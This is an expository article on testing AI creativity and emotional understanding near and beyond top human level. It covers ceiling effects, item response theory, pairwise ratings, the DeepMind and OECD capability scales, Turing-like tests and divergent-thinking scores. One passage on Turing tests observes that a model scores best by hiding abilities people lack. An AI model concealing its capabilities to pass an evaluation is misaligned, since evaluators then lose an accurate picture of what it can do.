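# Tests of creativity and emotional understanding for AI systems at and above the best human level

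## What the tests must measure, and why ordinary tests lose resolution at the top

Tests of creativity measure how well someone produces ideas that are both new and good. Tests of emotional understanding measure how well someone works out what another person feels, why, and what would change that feeling. Psychologists built most of these tests for ordinary people, such as students, job applicants and patients. AI researchers now give the same tests to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They have also added benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), mostly to rank models.

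Both kinds of test become less able to distinguish between systems when the systems get good. Suppose two systems each outscore nineteen people in twenty. One may be near-human on the task, performing about as well as able people do, while the other may be superhuman, performing better than every person. If both score 97%, the test can't show which one is superhuman.

Telling them apart requires a human baseline, meaning the scores of a stated group of people on the same task under the same conditions. Researchers usually interpret a system's score as a percentile rank, the share of the group that the score exceeds, and Google DeepMind has proposed levels of AI capability based on such ranks. These ranks are unreliable at the top of the scale. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind framework for comparing AI systems with people, considers requiring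 a system to reach the best score in the human sample, but points out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The best of 100 randomly chosen adults will be somewhere near the 99th percentile, and tens of millions of adults worldwide are above the 99th percentile, so a system that beats all 100 may still be worse than many other adults.

### Creativity

Most creativity researchers use the standard definition, under which a creative product is both original and effective. AI researchers tend to say "novel and high-quality" and mean much the same thing. Requiring both qualities excludes a random string of words, which is novel but worthless, and a competent copy of a famous poem, which is good but not novel.

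Kim and Runco observe in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* that agreement on the definition has not led to agreement on how to score creativity. If an idea is rated 1 for originality and 0 for effectiveness, a plain average gives it 0.5, the same as an idea rated 0.5 on both. They instead propose a weighted geometric mean, which raises each rating to a power that reflects its weight and multiplies the results, so a zero on either rating gives zero overall.

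Quality is the harder half of creativity to measure. Burnell and colleagues call it highly subjective and specific to each field, especially when the output has entirely new features. This makes superhuman creativity hard to test for, because work beyond the human range would presumably have many features that no judge has seen before.

Many creativity tests measure only divergent thinking, the ability to produce many varied and unusual answers to an open question, such as what a bottle could be used for. Divergent thinking is one part of creativity and a poor stand-in for the rest. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran 17 language models through eight tasks in divergent thinking, creative writing and logical reasoning, and found that a high score in one domain rarely carried over to another. A system that lists uses for a bottle better than any person may therefore still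 write forgettable stories. The paper also separates novelty from diversity, because a model can give many different answers that are each quite ordinary.

### Emotional understanding

The most widely used account of emotional ability comes from the psychologists who introduced the idea of emotional intelligence in 1990 and their collaborator. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey (2016), in *The Ability Model of Emotional Intelligence*, define it as the ability to reason validly with emotions and emotional information, and to use emotions to enhance thought. Their four-branch model sorts the problems involved into four areas:

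- **Perceiving emotion:** reading feelings in a face, a voice or someone's words and, at the hard end, spotting a feeling that someone is faking.
- **Using emotion:** letting a mood serve the task, for instance doing detailed work when sad.
- **Understanding emotion:** knowing what brings a feeling on, how feelings mix, and how one is likely to turn into another, as anger may turn into satisfaction.
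- **Managing emotion:** choosing what will keep up, weaken or strengthen a feeling, in oneself or in someone else.

The four branches describe kinds of problem, and the evidence is mixed on whether people have four matching abilities. In 2016 the three authors accepted that no distinct ability for using emotion had shown up in the test data. A later version of their test fits a four-part structure better, but understanding and managing correlate at 0.91, which makes them close to one ability. The emotional understanding that matters for AI systems draws mainly on perceiving, understanding and managing other people's emotions. An AI system may not have moods, so using one's own moods to think has no obvious counterpart in it.

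A speaker can sound warm without understanding what the listener feels. "I'm so sorry, that must be really hard" fits almost any bad news, whether the listener is grieving, ashamed or secretly relieved. In people, warmth and emotional understanding are only weakly related. Mayer, Caruso and Salovey cite a correlation of 0.25 between tested emotional intelligence and agreeableness, the personality trait closest to niceness, so each accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. People's ratings of their own skill are even less useful. *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2* (Mayer, Caruso and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of −0.07 between ability-test scores and self-ratings among 3,000 North American adults. Language models can produce endless sympathetic phrases, so a useful test has to require something that warmth cannot supply, such as a correct account of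 why the person is upset.

### Reliability, validity and the ceiling effect

Reliability is how consistent a score would be across different questions, judges or attempts. Psychologists usually report it as one number between 0 and 1. The MSCEIT 2, the 2025 revision of the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test, has 83 scored questions and a good overall reliability of 0.88. Scores have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. The textbook formula for the standard error of a score, $15\sqrt{1-0.88}$, gives 5.2 points, or a 95% margin of about ±10.

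That single margin does not show how much less precise the test is for high scorers. When Mayer, Caruso and colleagues calculated the margin separately for each level of ability, it was ±8.8 points for someone scoring 85 and ±14.7 for someone scoring 130, even though they had tried to even out the precision by dropping redundant easy questions and keeping hard ones. The true level of a person who scores 130 could therefore lie anywhere from about 115 to 145. If abilities follow the usual bell curve, about one adult in six is above 115 and about one in 740 is above 145. A test this imprecise cannot identify the best person in a large company, let alone a machine that is better than everyone.

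The usual cause is the ceiling effect, in which many test-takers score near the maximum and the differences between their scores disappear. The original MSCEIT had a severe ceiling effect. *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?* (Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues, 2014) analyzed the answers of 729 French-speaking Belgians question by question. The test gave most of its information about people more than one standard deviation below the average. People of average and high ability mostly gave the same answers, and the researchers concluded that the test suited groups likely to score low, such as some clinical ones.

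AI researchers call the same problem saturation. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level anyone has observed. By their index, 29 of 60 widely used text benchmarks showed high or very high saturation. They rightly distinguish saturation from reaching human level, since a test can still measure differences between models that have passed the human average.

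Validity is how far a score reflects the ability that the test's makers claim to measure. A test can be reliable without being valid. For example, a model that was trained on the questions will score well every time, even if it lacks the ability. Some emotion tests use consensus scoring, which counts the answer most people gave as correct. Such a test may rank ordinary people sensibly but penalize anyone far above them. Fiori and colleagues give the example of fake smiles, which only a small group of experts can reliably spot. If most people take a fake smile for a real one, the answer key will be wrong, and an expert who recognizes the fake will lose the mark.

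### Item response theory and the cost of easy questions

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty on one shared scale. The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model, also called the Rasch model. If a test-taker has ability $\theta$ and a question has difficulty $b$, then

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}.$$

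When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 95% at three units above. A common extension multiplies $\theta-b$ by each question's discrimination, $a$, which measures how sharply the question separates test-takers of different ability.

A worked example shows how much the choice of questions matters. System A answers 95% of a set of easy questions correctly and system B answers 99%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with the usual 5% two-sided test, each system must answer about

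$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\right]}{(p_B-p_A)^2}$$

questions, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.95 and 0.99 this gives $7.85 \times 0.0574 / 0.0016$, or about 280 questions each. A test of 83 such questions would detect the difference only about one time in three.

A test of the same two systems needs less than a tenth as many questions if the questions are hard enough that A succeeds half the time. On the easy questions, A's odds of success were 95 to 5, or 19, and B's were 99 to 1, or 99. Under the one-parameter model, the ratio between the two systems' odds is the same on every question, here 99/19, or about 5.2. A's odds on the hard questions are 1, so B's are about 5.2, which is a success rate of about 84%. The formula now gives $7.85 \times 0.385 / 0.115$, or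 about 26 questions each.

Harder questions help only up to a point. If they are so hard that A gets 1% right and B gets 5%, it again takes about 280 questions to tell the two apart. A question is most informative when its difficulty matches the test-taker's ability. In the one-parameter model, the information a question yields about a test-taker is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 99%, or about 25 times less. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) makes the same point about whole benchmarks, whose power to separate strong systems depends on the few questions near the limit of what those systems can do. A test can also separate strong systems better than weak ones. Most tasks in ProofGrid, a benchmark of logical proofs presented in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), separate middling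 models well, and several separate the best ones, but none separates the weakest well.

The example assumes that one ability governs both sets of questions, which may not hold. A's extra mistakes on the easy set could be slips, or they could come from faults in the test. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) found that many benchmark questions with low discrimination had the wrong answer in the key. If 4% of the key is wrong and B has memorized the key, B's lead on the easy questions does not predict how it will do on the hard ones.

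Adaptive testing applies the theory. After each answer, a program updates its estimate of the test-taker's ability, then picks the question that would be most informative at that level. Hofmann and colleagues used this method to get steadier and more valid results on MMLU, a large general-knowledge benchmark, with a fiftieth of the questions. But if the pool contains nothing that the best people find hard, the program will run out of useful questions for them and for any system above them.

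Adding harder questions raises a further problem. Item response theory estimates difficulty from answers, so a question that nobody has solved is known to be hard but cannot be placed on the scale. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, therefore measures difficulty without test-takers. His questions ask for the continuation of a sequence, and a program generates each one from a hidden rule, so the examiner knows the answer without having to solve anything. The difficulty is the number of bits needed to describe the rule, given the visible part of the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps a small language model needs to carry it out. Across twelve models, this measure correlated at −0.79 with success, and the method could produce checked questions well beyond the reach of the strongest model. This is an impressive way around the ceiling for puzzles with a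 hidden rule, but a short story has no such rule for an examiner to start from.

Samples of the world's best novelists or therapists will always be small, which also makes questions harder to calibrate. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) explains that when every observed test-taker above some ability level passes a question and every one below it fails, the estimate of the question's discrimination never settles on a value. This is more likely to happen by chance in a small sample.

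### Pairwise ratings

Where no answer key exists, judges can compare two pieces of work and say which is better. The Bradley-Terry model turns many such verdicts into scores. If contestants $i$ and $j$ have strengths $\beta_i$ and $\beta_j$, then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\beta_i}}{e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

This is the one-parameter model again, with the opponent in place of the question. The Elo system, which comes from chess, uses the same curve in different units:

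$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_i-R_j)/400}}.$$

One Bradley-Terry unit is about 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 Elo points means winning 64% of the time, and the gap between systems A and B in the example above is about 287 points. The practical difference is that the Bradley-Terry method fits all the verdicts at once, while Elo adjusts the ratings after each contest by $R_i' = R_i + K(S-P)$. Here $S$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, $P$ is the predicted chance of winning, and $K$ sets the size of the adjustment.

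Ratings of this kind have no upper limit. If each new system beats the last one 64% of the time, the top rating rises by 100 points each time. But the method needs opponents of similar strength. When a system wins every comparison, its best-fitting Bradley-Terry strength is infinite, so readers can tell that the system is ahead but not by how much.

The ratings also don't show where human performance falls. The formulas use only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction. The best-known example is Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the leading models of four companies were rated between 1,481 and 1,503 there in March 2026. Under the formula, that 22-point gap gives the highest-rated of the four a 53% chance of beating the lowest, a difference that would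 take roughly 2,000 votes to detect reliably. The 1,503 rating doesn't show how a professional writer would do, because Arena rates models only against one another. To place human performance on such a scale, people have to do the same tasks and have their work compared with the models' work, preferably by judges who do not know which work is whose.

Three problems recur in the cases that follow. Many tests have too few questions that the best people find hard, so people near the top of the human range get similar scores. Most creative work and many emotional situations have no agreed right answer to mark against. The people or language models that judge in place of an answer key may be less able than the writer or listener whose work they judge.

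## Scales of capability levels from Google DeepMind and the OECD

Google DeepMind and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy, have each published a scale that compares AI capability with human ability. DeepMind's levels depend on the share of people a system outperforms, while the OECD describes in words what a system at each level can do. Both scales become hard to apply near the top of the human range, where evaluators need to distinguish near-human systems from superhuman ones.

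### DeepMind's percentile levels

*Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out DeepMind's original levels. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that is at least as capable as a person at most tasks. The scale runs from level 0, for software without AI, to level 5.

| Level | Threshold | Single-task systems placed there in 2023 |
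|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional (at first called "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5. Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero |

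The Google DeepMind scale rates breadth separately, so a system can be Superhuman at one task and Emerging overall. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged chatbots such as ChatGPT to be Competent at short essays and Emerging at most other tasks.

At the Competent level and above, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English. The choice of group can change a system's level. Suppose one adult in ten writes fiction seriously, and a system writes better stories than all the other adults and half of those writers. It would be Expert if the group were all adults, because it beats 95% of them, but it is Competent among fiction writers because it beats only 50% of them.

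Morris and colleagues did not quite follow their own rule when they rated DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert. They gave it that rating because its images were better than most people could draw. By their definition, an Expert system has to beat nine in ten of the people who can draw, which is a much higher standard. This mistake is easy to make with creative skills because there is no agreed point at which someone counts as able to draw, whereas it is much clearer whether someone can read and write.

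"Levels of AGI" (2023) contains no benchmark. It proposes that a future one cover creativity and interpersonal intelligence, and says that some of the tasks would probably be open-ended and need qualitative judgement.

### DeepMind's 2026 protocol

The framework that Burnell and colleagues published in March 2026 comes closer to a test procedure. Examiners first give the system a broad set of tasks. These should be private, so that the system cannot have trained on the answers, and an independent third party should audit them. A large sample of people then does the same tasks with the same instructions, answer formats and tools. Finally, the examiners calculate what share of the sample the system outperforms on each of ten mental faculties, and plot the results as a profile.

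Eight of the faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the eight.

The human baseline is a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to a US high-school diploma. This group suits tests of abilities that everyone uses, such as memory, but for skills that few people practise, it sets a much lower bar than the 2023 levels did. The fiction-writing system in the example above would score at about the 95th percentile of this group, although half of all serious writers are better than it.

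The framework includes emotional understanding as part of social cognition, which also covers reading faces and tones of voice, reasoning about other people's beliefs and emotions, and social skills such as cooperation, negotiation and persuasion. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they named social cognition as one of the five faculties with the largest gap in evaluations, and DeepMind offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five.

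Creativity is not among the ten faculties. Besides the subjectivity of quality, Burnell and colleagues cite disagreement among researchers about what creativity is and how to measure it. They add that novelty and quality are arguably features of intelligent behaviour in general, which would make creativity hard to isolate. The framework instead covers some of its ingredients: cognitive flexibility (switching between ways of thinking and producing a wide variety of ideas), world knowledge, and problem solving, which includes coming up with new scientific hypotheses. This choice is defensible for a general test of cognition, but a system could score highest on every ingredient and still write dull stories. Hou and colleagues found weak links between creative domains, which makes this a real possibility.

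The framework's most demanding profile is the 99th percentile on all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues warn that even this would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample covers the full scope of human ability. Requiring the best score in the sample would be stricter, but the maximum is uncertain. There is, however, an exact answer to how many people outside a sample might still be better than a system that beats everyone in it.

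### What a human sample can show

Suppose a share $p$ of all people would beat the system on some test. The chance that one randomly chosen person fails to beat it is $1-p$, and the chance that $n$ randomly chosen people all fail is $(1-p)^n$. If nobody in the sample beats the system, the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this outcome would have had only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

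The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

With a sample of 201 people, the size of one creativity sample in a later section, the bound is 1.5%. The world has roughly six billion adults, so up to 90 million of them could still be better than the system. With 100,000 people, the size of a sample in the research on divergent thinking, the bound falls to 0.003%, or about 180,000 adults.

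The same calculation gives the minimum sample size for each of the 2023 levels when the system beats everyone in the sample. Competent requires five people, Expert 29 and Exceptional 299. Beating all 201 people in a sample is therefore not enough to establish the 99th percentile. If one person in the sample beats the system, Exceptional requires 473 people.

No realistic sample of people can establish that a system has reached the Superhuman level. If exactly one person in the world could beat the system, a random sample would need to contain 95% of the world's population to have a 95% chance of including that person.

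Real studies support weaker conclusions than the formula suggests. It assumes that participants are a random sample of the population, but people who sign up for paid online studies are not. It also assumes that the test leaves room for someone to outscore the system. If the system and the ablest people all get full marks, nobody beats the system, and the tiny value of $3/n$ reflects the ceiling effect. Researchers can't solve the problem by fitting a curve to the scores and extending it. On a bell curve, the top one person in 100,000 starts about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, and the top one in six billion about 6.3. A sample of 100,000 people contains almost no information about whether the curve still holds between those two points.

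Recruiting champions helps because competitions have already largely identified the best players. If a million people have entered tournaments that reliably bring the best player to the top, beating the winner in a single match is evidence about all million. It is probably also evidence about many people who didn't enter, since people who are very good at something are more likely than others to compete at it.

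Chess is close to this ideal, but even in chess, one match can leave doubt. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997, but lost one of the six games, and Morris and colleagues rate it Exceptional. They reserve Superhuman for later programs such as AlphaZero and Stockfish. Novelists have prizes and sales figures, but these depend on taste, timing and marketing as well as ability, so researchers may not think to invite the best living novelist. Emotional understanding is harder still, since no world championship identifies the people who are best at comforting a grieving friend. Beating well-chosen experts is much better evidence than beating 201 volunteers, but how much better depends on how those experts came to be regarded as the best.

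### The OECD's described levels

The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticises definitions of superhuman AI such as "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and hard to measure in practice. The OECD's alternative is the AI Capability Indicators, nine scales with five levels each, which it released in beta in June 2025. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024.

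Level 1 on each scale covers problems that AI researchers have already solved, and Level 5 is performance that simulates all aspects of the corresponding human ability. The published rating is the highest level at which AI performs robustly and reliably. Ideally, ratings would be based on formal tests that both people and AI systems have taken, but the OECD acknowledges that creativity and social interaction lack such tests, so it relies on expert judgement for them. The table summarizes the two scales.

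| Level | Creativity | Social interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Useful imitations, such as a recipe with one ingredient sensibly replaced | Scripted responses; can detect that someone is there |
| 2 | Useful and new work, such as a story that blends science fiction with historical fiction | Picks up emotion from tone and context; recognises individuals and recalls past events |
| 3 | Useful, new and surprising work, such as an installation that combines visual art, music and interaction | Reads body language, infers intentions and handles simple group situations |
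| 4 | Work refined by repeated search to suit its context, with the creativity of the general population, such as a funny and personal wedding speech | Understands how intense an emotion is and how it affects behaviour; can judge when to interrupt a group |
| 5 | Transformative work on a par with world-class creators, arising from the system's own goals, such as a fashion style that comes to dominate the market | Deep emotional understanding, unlimited social memory and an easy fit in any social setting |

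The OECD placed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, at level 2 for social interaction. It credited the model with strong social memory, but marked it down for having no body, no sense of identity and limited social perception. The OECD also placed Sony's robot dog AIBO at level 2, because it has a body and a basic identity but is worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems.

On creativity, the experts found that AI systems could produce valuable, novel and surprising work, which corresponds to level 3. Their evidence for surprise included the unexpectedly efficient strategies found by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. But the same chapter lists as a remaining challenge that most generative systems struggle to produce surprising outputs. A reader could fairly conclude that AI as a whole was at level 3 in creativity and that a typical chatbot was at level 2.

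These ratings date from November 2024, before GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 came out, so they are of little use for judging current systems. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (OECD, 2026), a working paper, compares the AI levels on the nine scales with what different occupations require. The OECD found AI to be furthest from jobs that need contextual judgement, interpersonal understanding, complex decision-making and responsibility. This result depends on the underlying ratings, and two of the nine scales rest largely on expert judgement.

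### Whether two raters could agree on the top levels

For creativity and social interaction, the OECD's experts placed no system at level 4 or 5, so their ratings can't show whether those levels are usable. Two raters could apply the description of level 5 correctly and still disagree. In an imaginary case, a system writes novels to order. Critics acclaim them, readers around the world buy them, and human novelists begin to copy their style. One rater chooses level 5 because the work is transformative and on a par with world-class authors. Another rejects level 5 because a publisher commissioned every book, and the description requires a system to decide for itself what to produce and when, "driven by its intrinsic goals".

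The second rater may not be able to justify level 4 either. The description of level 4 includes an "iterative and blind exploratory search", and the finished books don't show how the system arrived at them. Some of the level 4 examples, such as a wedding speech or a thoughtful journal entry, also look easier for a language model than the multimedia installation at level 3. A chatbot could therefore get a 4 from a rater who relies on the examples and a 2 from one who relies on the described process.

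Much of this trouble comes from intentionality, which the OECD's creativity scale includes at the upper levels. The experts included it because they built the scale on accounts of human creativity, and they regard autonomy as a key part of notable human creativity. A policymaker who wants to know whether AI could replace a fashion designer needs to know whether it can decide what to design. But a rater can't see intentions in a piece of work, and there is no accepted test for them in a machine. The OECD drafted a tenth scale, for consciousness, and left it out of the beta release, but it kept authenticity and full agency in the description of creativity level 5. Morris and colleagues disagree with including intentionality, since their first principle is to measure what a system can do and ignore the process behind it. Their approach is better for detecting superhuman creativity, because under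 the OECD's description a system could write better books than any person and remain at level 3.

Embodiment causes a similar problem on the social interaction scale. The OECD's experts reason that full human interaction takes place over time between distinct individuals with bodies, so they include embodiment, social memory and identity alongside four social skills. At level 4, a system should adapt its gestures to the situation and be able to attract a waiter's attention. A text-only system could do neither, so it would get a low rating even if it understood callers' feelings better than any counsellor on a crisis line, where counsellors don't use their bodies either. Level 5 is meant to represent full human ability, but every person would fail it because it includes "unlimited, adaptive social memory" and "flawless contextual alignment", which no human being has.

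Researchers could measure the disagreement directly by giving two panels the same evidence about the same systems. The usual statistic is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the panels agree and $p_e$ is the share in which they would agree by chance. If both panels put nearly every system at level 2 or 3, chance agreement might be 50%, and an observed agreement of 70% would give a kappa of only 0.4. Separate ratings for output, process and embodiment would probably raise it, because the raters of the imaginary novels disagree about which of these matters, and might well agree on each one.

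The OECD's scales have no level for superhuman performance. The OECD says future extensions may add abilities beyond the human range, which it divides into two kinds. Quantitatively superhuman systems do what people do, but faster, more accurately or with more data, while qualitatively superhuman systems do things people cannot do at all. A machine that wrote better novels than anyone alive would not clearly fit either category.

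### Why imitation tests stop at human level

The OECD's level 5, which requires a system to simulate a human ability in full, has something in common with the Turing test, a test of machine intelligence that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 as the imitation game. A judge converses by text and tries to work out whether the other party is a person or a machine.

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) extended the idea well beyond conversation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* that October. Their study covered six tasks: captioning images, associating words, conversing, naming the main colour of an image, listing the objects in an image, and moving one's gaze across an image. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most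 tests, a judge saw one answer or one finished conversation and marked it as human or machine.

The study's 2025 preprint, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, combines these verdicts into a score called imitation detectability:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[P(\text{judged human} \mid \text{human}) + P(\text{judged machine} \mid \text{machine})\right].$$

The score is 1 if judges are always right and 0.5 if they are guessing, as they would be with a perfect imitator. For captions, human judges correctly identified 67% of the human answers and 46% of the machine answers, which gives 0.57. Conversations also scored 0.57 and word associations 0.53, so the models were close to passing by this measure.

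A superhuman system would score badly on this scale or, at best, look ordinary, so its score would not show that it was superhuman. Suppose a share $s$ of its answers are better than anything a person could produce, and the judge recognises them. The judge marks those answers as machine and everything else as human. That is right for every human answer and for a share $s$ of the machine's, so $D = (1+s)/2$. If a fifth of the machine's answers are beyond human ability, the score is 0.6. If all are, it is 1, the same as for a machine that produces gibberish. If the judge cannot recognise the better answers, the score may stay at 0.5, the same as for a machine that writes like an average person.

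In a live version of the test, judges questioned a person and GPT-3.5-Turbo side by side and identified them correctly every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model was recognizable mostly by its weaknesses, such as trouble expressing human emotions and stock refusals that mentioned being an AI. But they also point to technical questions about chemistry and physics, which the model could discuss more easily than most people can, so outperforming the person could also help judges identify it. When the researchers repeated the test with Meta's Llama 3 70B and turned off its safeguards, judges made some mistakes, though fewer as the conversations grew longer.

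Zhang and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well models imitated people and how well they scored on conventional measures of performance. In conversations between two AI systems, judges took BlenderBot, an early chatbot from Meta, for human 67% of the time. When two people talked to each other, judges took them for human 64% of the time. ChatGPT-3.5, a more capable system than BlenderBot, was slightly worse at imitating people.

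The result also depends heavily on the judge. A simple trained classifier correctly identified 72% of human captions and 83% of machine captions, far better than the human judges did. Part of its advantage came from training on more examples. When Zhang and colleagues trained it on only as many examples as people had seen in an experiment with feedback, the people did better on captions, but the classifier still did better on word associations.

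In a University of California San Diego study from May 2026, judges compared a model with a real person and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time (Popular AI, 2026, *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*). The model scored above parity, which is 50%, by acting like an ordinary person instead of a polished assistant, so the score isn't evidence of superhuman ability. *Advanced AI Passes the Turing Test for the First Time* (Neuroscience News) lists human fallibility and relatable mistakes among the things that convinced judges. The best way to raise a model's score on such a test is therefore to hide any abilities that people lack.

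Umang Bhatt and co-authors argued in *Science* in August 2026 that the Turing test still shapes how people talk about AGI and superintelligence, even though researchers largely gave it up as a formal benchmark years ago. They want evaluators to stop testing whether AI can imitate, match or replace a person, according to *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by CHIA, an AI research centre at Cambridge. The evidence above supports dropping imitation, but detecting superhuman ability still requires comparing AI with people. Researchers can keep the blind set-up of a Turing test and ask the judge which answer is better. This rewards a system for outperforming the person, provided that the judge can recognise the better answer.

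## Divergent-thinking tests taken by people and by models

Some creativity tests don't need a judge, so they avoid the problem of a weak one. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), which the psychologist Jay Olson developed, test-takers list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the list by how far apart the words' meanings are. People and language models can take the test under nearly the same conditions, and one study compared models with 100,000 people, which helps in detecting superhuman ability. However, a test-taker can reach a very high score without being creative.

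The alternative uses task is the most widely used test of divergent thinking. People list unusual uses for an everyday object such as a brick or a rope, and judges usually rate the answers. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, gave the test to 256 people and three chatbots. The chatbots did better on average, partly because some of the human ideas were poor, but the best human ideas were at least as good as the chatbots'.

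### How the DAT turns ten words into a score

The rules allow only single English nouns, with no proper names and no technical terms. Scoring takes four steps:

1. The program keeps the first seven valid words, so an occasional misspelling does no harm.
2. It looks up a vector for each word, which is a list of numbers that stands for the word's meaning. The vectors come from GloVe, a program that derives them from how often words occur together in a very large collection of text. Words that turn up in similar contexts get similar vectors.
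3. It calculates the distance between each pair of words as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. *Cat* is close to *dog* and further from *thimble*.
4. It averages the distances and multiplies by 100.

Seven words make 21 pairs, so the formula is

$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{21}\sum_{i<j}\left(1-\cos\theta_{ij}\right),$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the vectors of words $i$ and $j$. With only three words there are three pairs. If their distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the average is 0.8 and the score is 80. Scores could in theory run from 0 to 200, but most fall between 50 and 100.

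A single well-chosen word has a large effect on the score. Each word belongs to six of the 21 pairs, so replacing one word with another that is 0.1 further from each of the others adds $100 \times 0.6/21$, or 2.9 points. Human scores have a standard deviation of about 6.6, so this change would lift an average person to about the 67th percentile.

### The comparison with 100,000 people

The largest comparison of people and models is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026, *Scientific Reports*). The human sample had equal numbers of men and women and equal numbers from five age groups. About 80% were American, and the rest came from four other English-speaking countries. They had all taken the test on its public website after hearing about it from the news, social media or friends, so people who are curious about their own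 creativity are probably overrepresented. Each model took the test 500 times, in a new conversation each time.

GPT-4 scored above the human average, Google's GeminiPro scored about the same as people, and the other models in the main comparison, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, scored lower. A wider comparison added models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none reached the average score of the top half of people, and the top quarter and top tenth scored even higher. Olson, a co-author, concluded in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that "a big chunk of people" could still outperform the models on this task.

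The comparison with the top groups puts the models at a disadvantage because the researchers picked those groups by their scores on the same test. Some people in the top tenth scored that high partly by luck, so the group's average would fall if everyone in it took the test again. If the human average is 80.9, the standard deviation is 6.6 and scores follow a bell curve, the top tenth average about 92.4. With an illustrative reliability of 0.7, they would average about 88.9 on a second attempt. Luck has almost no effect on a model's average over 500 attempts, so it is fairer to compare that average with 88.9.

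The models' scores also depended on the prompt and on temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. When the prompt asked only for a list of ten words, every model scored lower than with the DAT instructions, so the models were at least responding to the request for different words. Asking for words with varied etymology raised the scores of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Asking for opposites lowered them, because opposites such as *light* and *darkness* are close in meaning. At the highest of three temperatures, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, which was better than 72% of people.

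### Scores of newer models

These models are old, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and even the wider comparison stops in mid-2025. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for 55 models, including some from early 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest average, 91.7. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored 89.7, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.6.

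How many people a given score beats depends on the human sample. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) uses a reference group with an average of 78.3, while *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses one with an average of 80.9. The table converts two model scores to percentile ranks in each group. The ranks in the first two rows assume that human scores follow a bell curve, and the rank in the last row is as reported.

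| Human sample | People | Average (SD) | Rank of 85.6 (GPT-4, high temperature) | Rank of 91.7 (GPT-5.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CreativityNeuro* | 9,297 | 78.3 (6.7) | 86th | 98th |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 26,585 | 80.9 (6.6) | 76th | 95th |
| Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues | 100,000 | – | 72nd | – |

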